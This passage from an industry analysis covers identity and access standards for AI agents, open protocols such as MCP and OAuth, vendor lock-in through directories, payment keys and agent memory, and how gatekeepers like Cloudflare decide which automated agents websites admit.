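South warns in the white paper for the OpenID Foundation that vendors could each develop a proprietary identity system for agents. Developers would then waste time building one-off connections, and each system would have its own weaknesses. A company with agents from five vendors might also need five different shutdown procedures.

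Openly published designs can still duplicate one another. George Fletcher counted 32 public IETF drafts about agents and delegation, several of which overlapped. Kasselman and colleagues complain that many designers work in isolation and reinvent existing mechanisms. They hope that fitting the existing standards together first will show engineers which gaps are real. Cisco's framework is also open, but developers will have more work if their agents need it for some services and OAuth for others.

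The advocates of reuse also have something to gain. Kasselman works for Defakto Security, and his co-authors include employees of Okta and Ping Identity. All three companies sell identity products built on existing standards. WorkOS, which sells login systems to software developers, supported the completion of South's white paper. Keeping OAuth would protect what these companies have built, but it would also protect the work of their customers, who have spent years learning to run it safely.

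By contrast, the panel in Amsterdam wanted new building blocks for agent access. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the panelists agreed that OAuth was designed for people, who get broad and lasting access after careful checks, whereas agents need narrow access that a service can grant and revoke quickly. OAuth can already meet part of that need, so the case for new building blocks is strongest where OAuth offers no good solution, such as when an agent serves several people with different rights.

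It isn't clear which organisation should write the new parts. Ashley (2026), an industry analyst, reports in *MCP Dev Summit 2026* that maintainers from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI said in April that MCP would not expand into identity. By November, their roadmap included a standard way for agents to connect under their own identity. The two are consistent if MCP only adopts what the OAuth and WIMSE groups produce, but then MCP can progress only as fast as those groups do.

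### Where customers get locked in

An open specification makes it easier to replace the program on either side of a connection. A company can switch from Claude to another agent that supports MCP and keep its MCP servers. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, gave this as a reason to support the foundation, saying that open standards let people build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in".

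He added that developers had built and run many MCP servers on Cloudflare, which earns money when they do. The protocol doesn't make it easy to leave, because a server may store its data in Cloudflare's databases and use its login tools, and a developer who moves to another host has to replace both. Cloudflare and Anthropic each publish or support an open layer and sell a service alongside it.

A directory can also give one company influence over an open system. MCP has a community registry of public servers, and Anthropic keeps a separate directory of connectors for Claude. When Anthropic donated MCP, its directory had just over 75 entries, a small fraction of the servers in use. Anthropic has good reason to be selective, because a malicious server could steal data. But many users will choose from the list their agent shows them, so the developer of an unlisted server may struggle to find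 customers even if the server fully complies with MCP.

Payment networks are harder to avoid. A shop could write its own software for Visa's protocol, but it would still need Visa's keys to recognise the agents, and an agent that Visa had removed couldn't get back in by following the specification. An open standard prevents lock-in here only if shops can also accept keys from somebody else.

When a company switches from Claude Tag to another vendor's agent, the hardest thing to move may be what the old agent has learned. The newsletter alphasignalai argues in *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership* that companies can adopt the agent if it works but should not let their working memory become private to the product. A company can create new accounts for a new agent at GitHub and elsewhere, but the old agent's notes on who handles refunds or why a project stopped are harder to replace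 unless the company has kept the same information in its own documents.

Customers of closed products also depend on what happens to the vendor. Four of the 16 companies in the Agent Security Index have changed hands or sold the relevant business since November 2025. After Cisco bought Astrix, Astrix announced on its website that it no longer sold new licences separately. Customers of an open product could keep running the last version and pay someone else to maintain it, though few would want to do so for long with a security product.

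Open-source companies can raise their prices and change their terms too, but an open licence gives their customers alternatives. Early in 2026, Bitwarden roughly doubled the price of its Premium plan to about $20 a year, and the words "always free" briefly disappeared from its website. Spearrin said that removing the words was a marketing mistake, which the company reversed, and that Bitwarden would keep the free plan. If it dropped the plan, users could switch to Vaultwarden, an independent server that works with Bitwarden's apps.

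### Who decides which agents a website admits?

The same questions apply to the web as a whole, where a few companies filter traffic for many sites. South argues that protecting the open web "from lockdown" will require reliable authentication of agents. Site owners who can't distinguish well-behaved agents from abusive ones may block all automated visitors or put every page behind a login, which would also shut out people and small search engines. Recognising an agent's operator would allow a milder response, such as limiting the number of requests.

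Critics of this approach worry about the companies that do the checking. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its web crawlers to get around sites' restrictions, and removed it from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that its software was fetching pages to answer individual users' questions, which it considered different from crawling. Cloudflare's decision affected how Perplexity's software was treated at many sites whose owners had no part in the dispute.

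Web Bot Auth needs no central list, so it doesn't create this power by itself. But most site owners won't want to judge thousands of unfamiliar operators, so they will use the settings of the company that already protects their site. Cloudflare is in a particularly strong position because one of its employees co-wrote the specification, it checks signatures for its customers, and it hosts agents and MCP servers.

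Email standards are open and anyone can run a mail server, but messages from a small server may go unread if Google's or Microsoft's filters flag the server as suspicious. Most people want spam filters, and adding them did not require closing the standards. Similarly, a new agent operator could have a valid signature that nobody will accept.

Site owners could limit the power of any one gatekeeper by choosing between several lists, or by letting unknown operators make a small number of requests until they have a track record. A company that keeps a list could publish its criteria and let operators appeal. These measures would be less convenient for Cloudflare and its competitors. Site owners could still refuse an agent, but they would decide this themselves instead of relying on a default setting.
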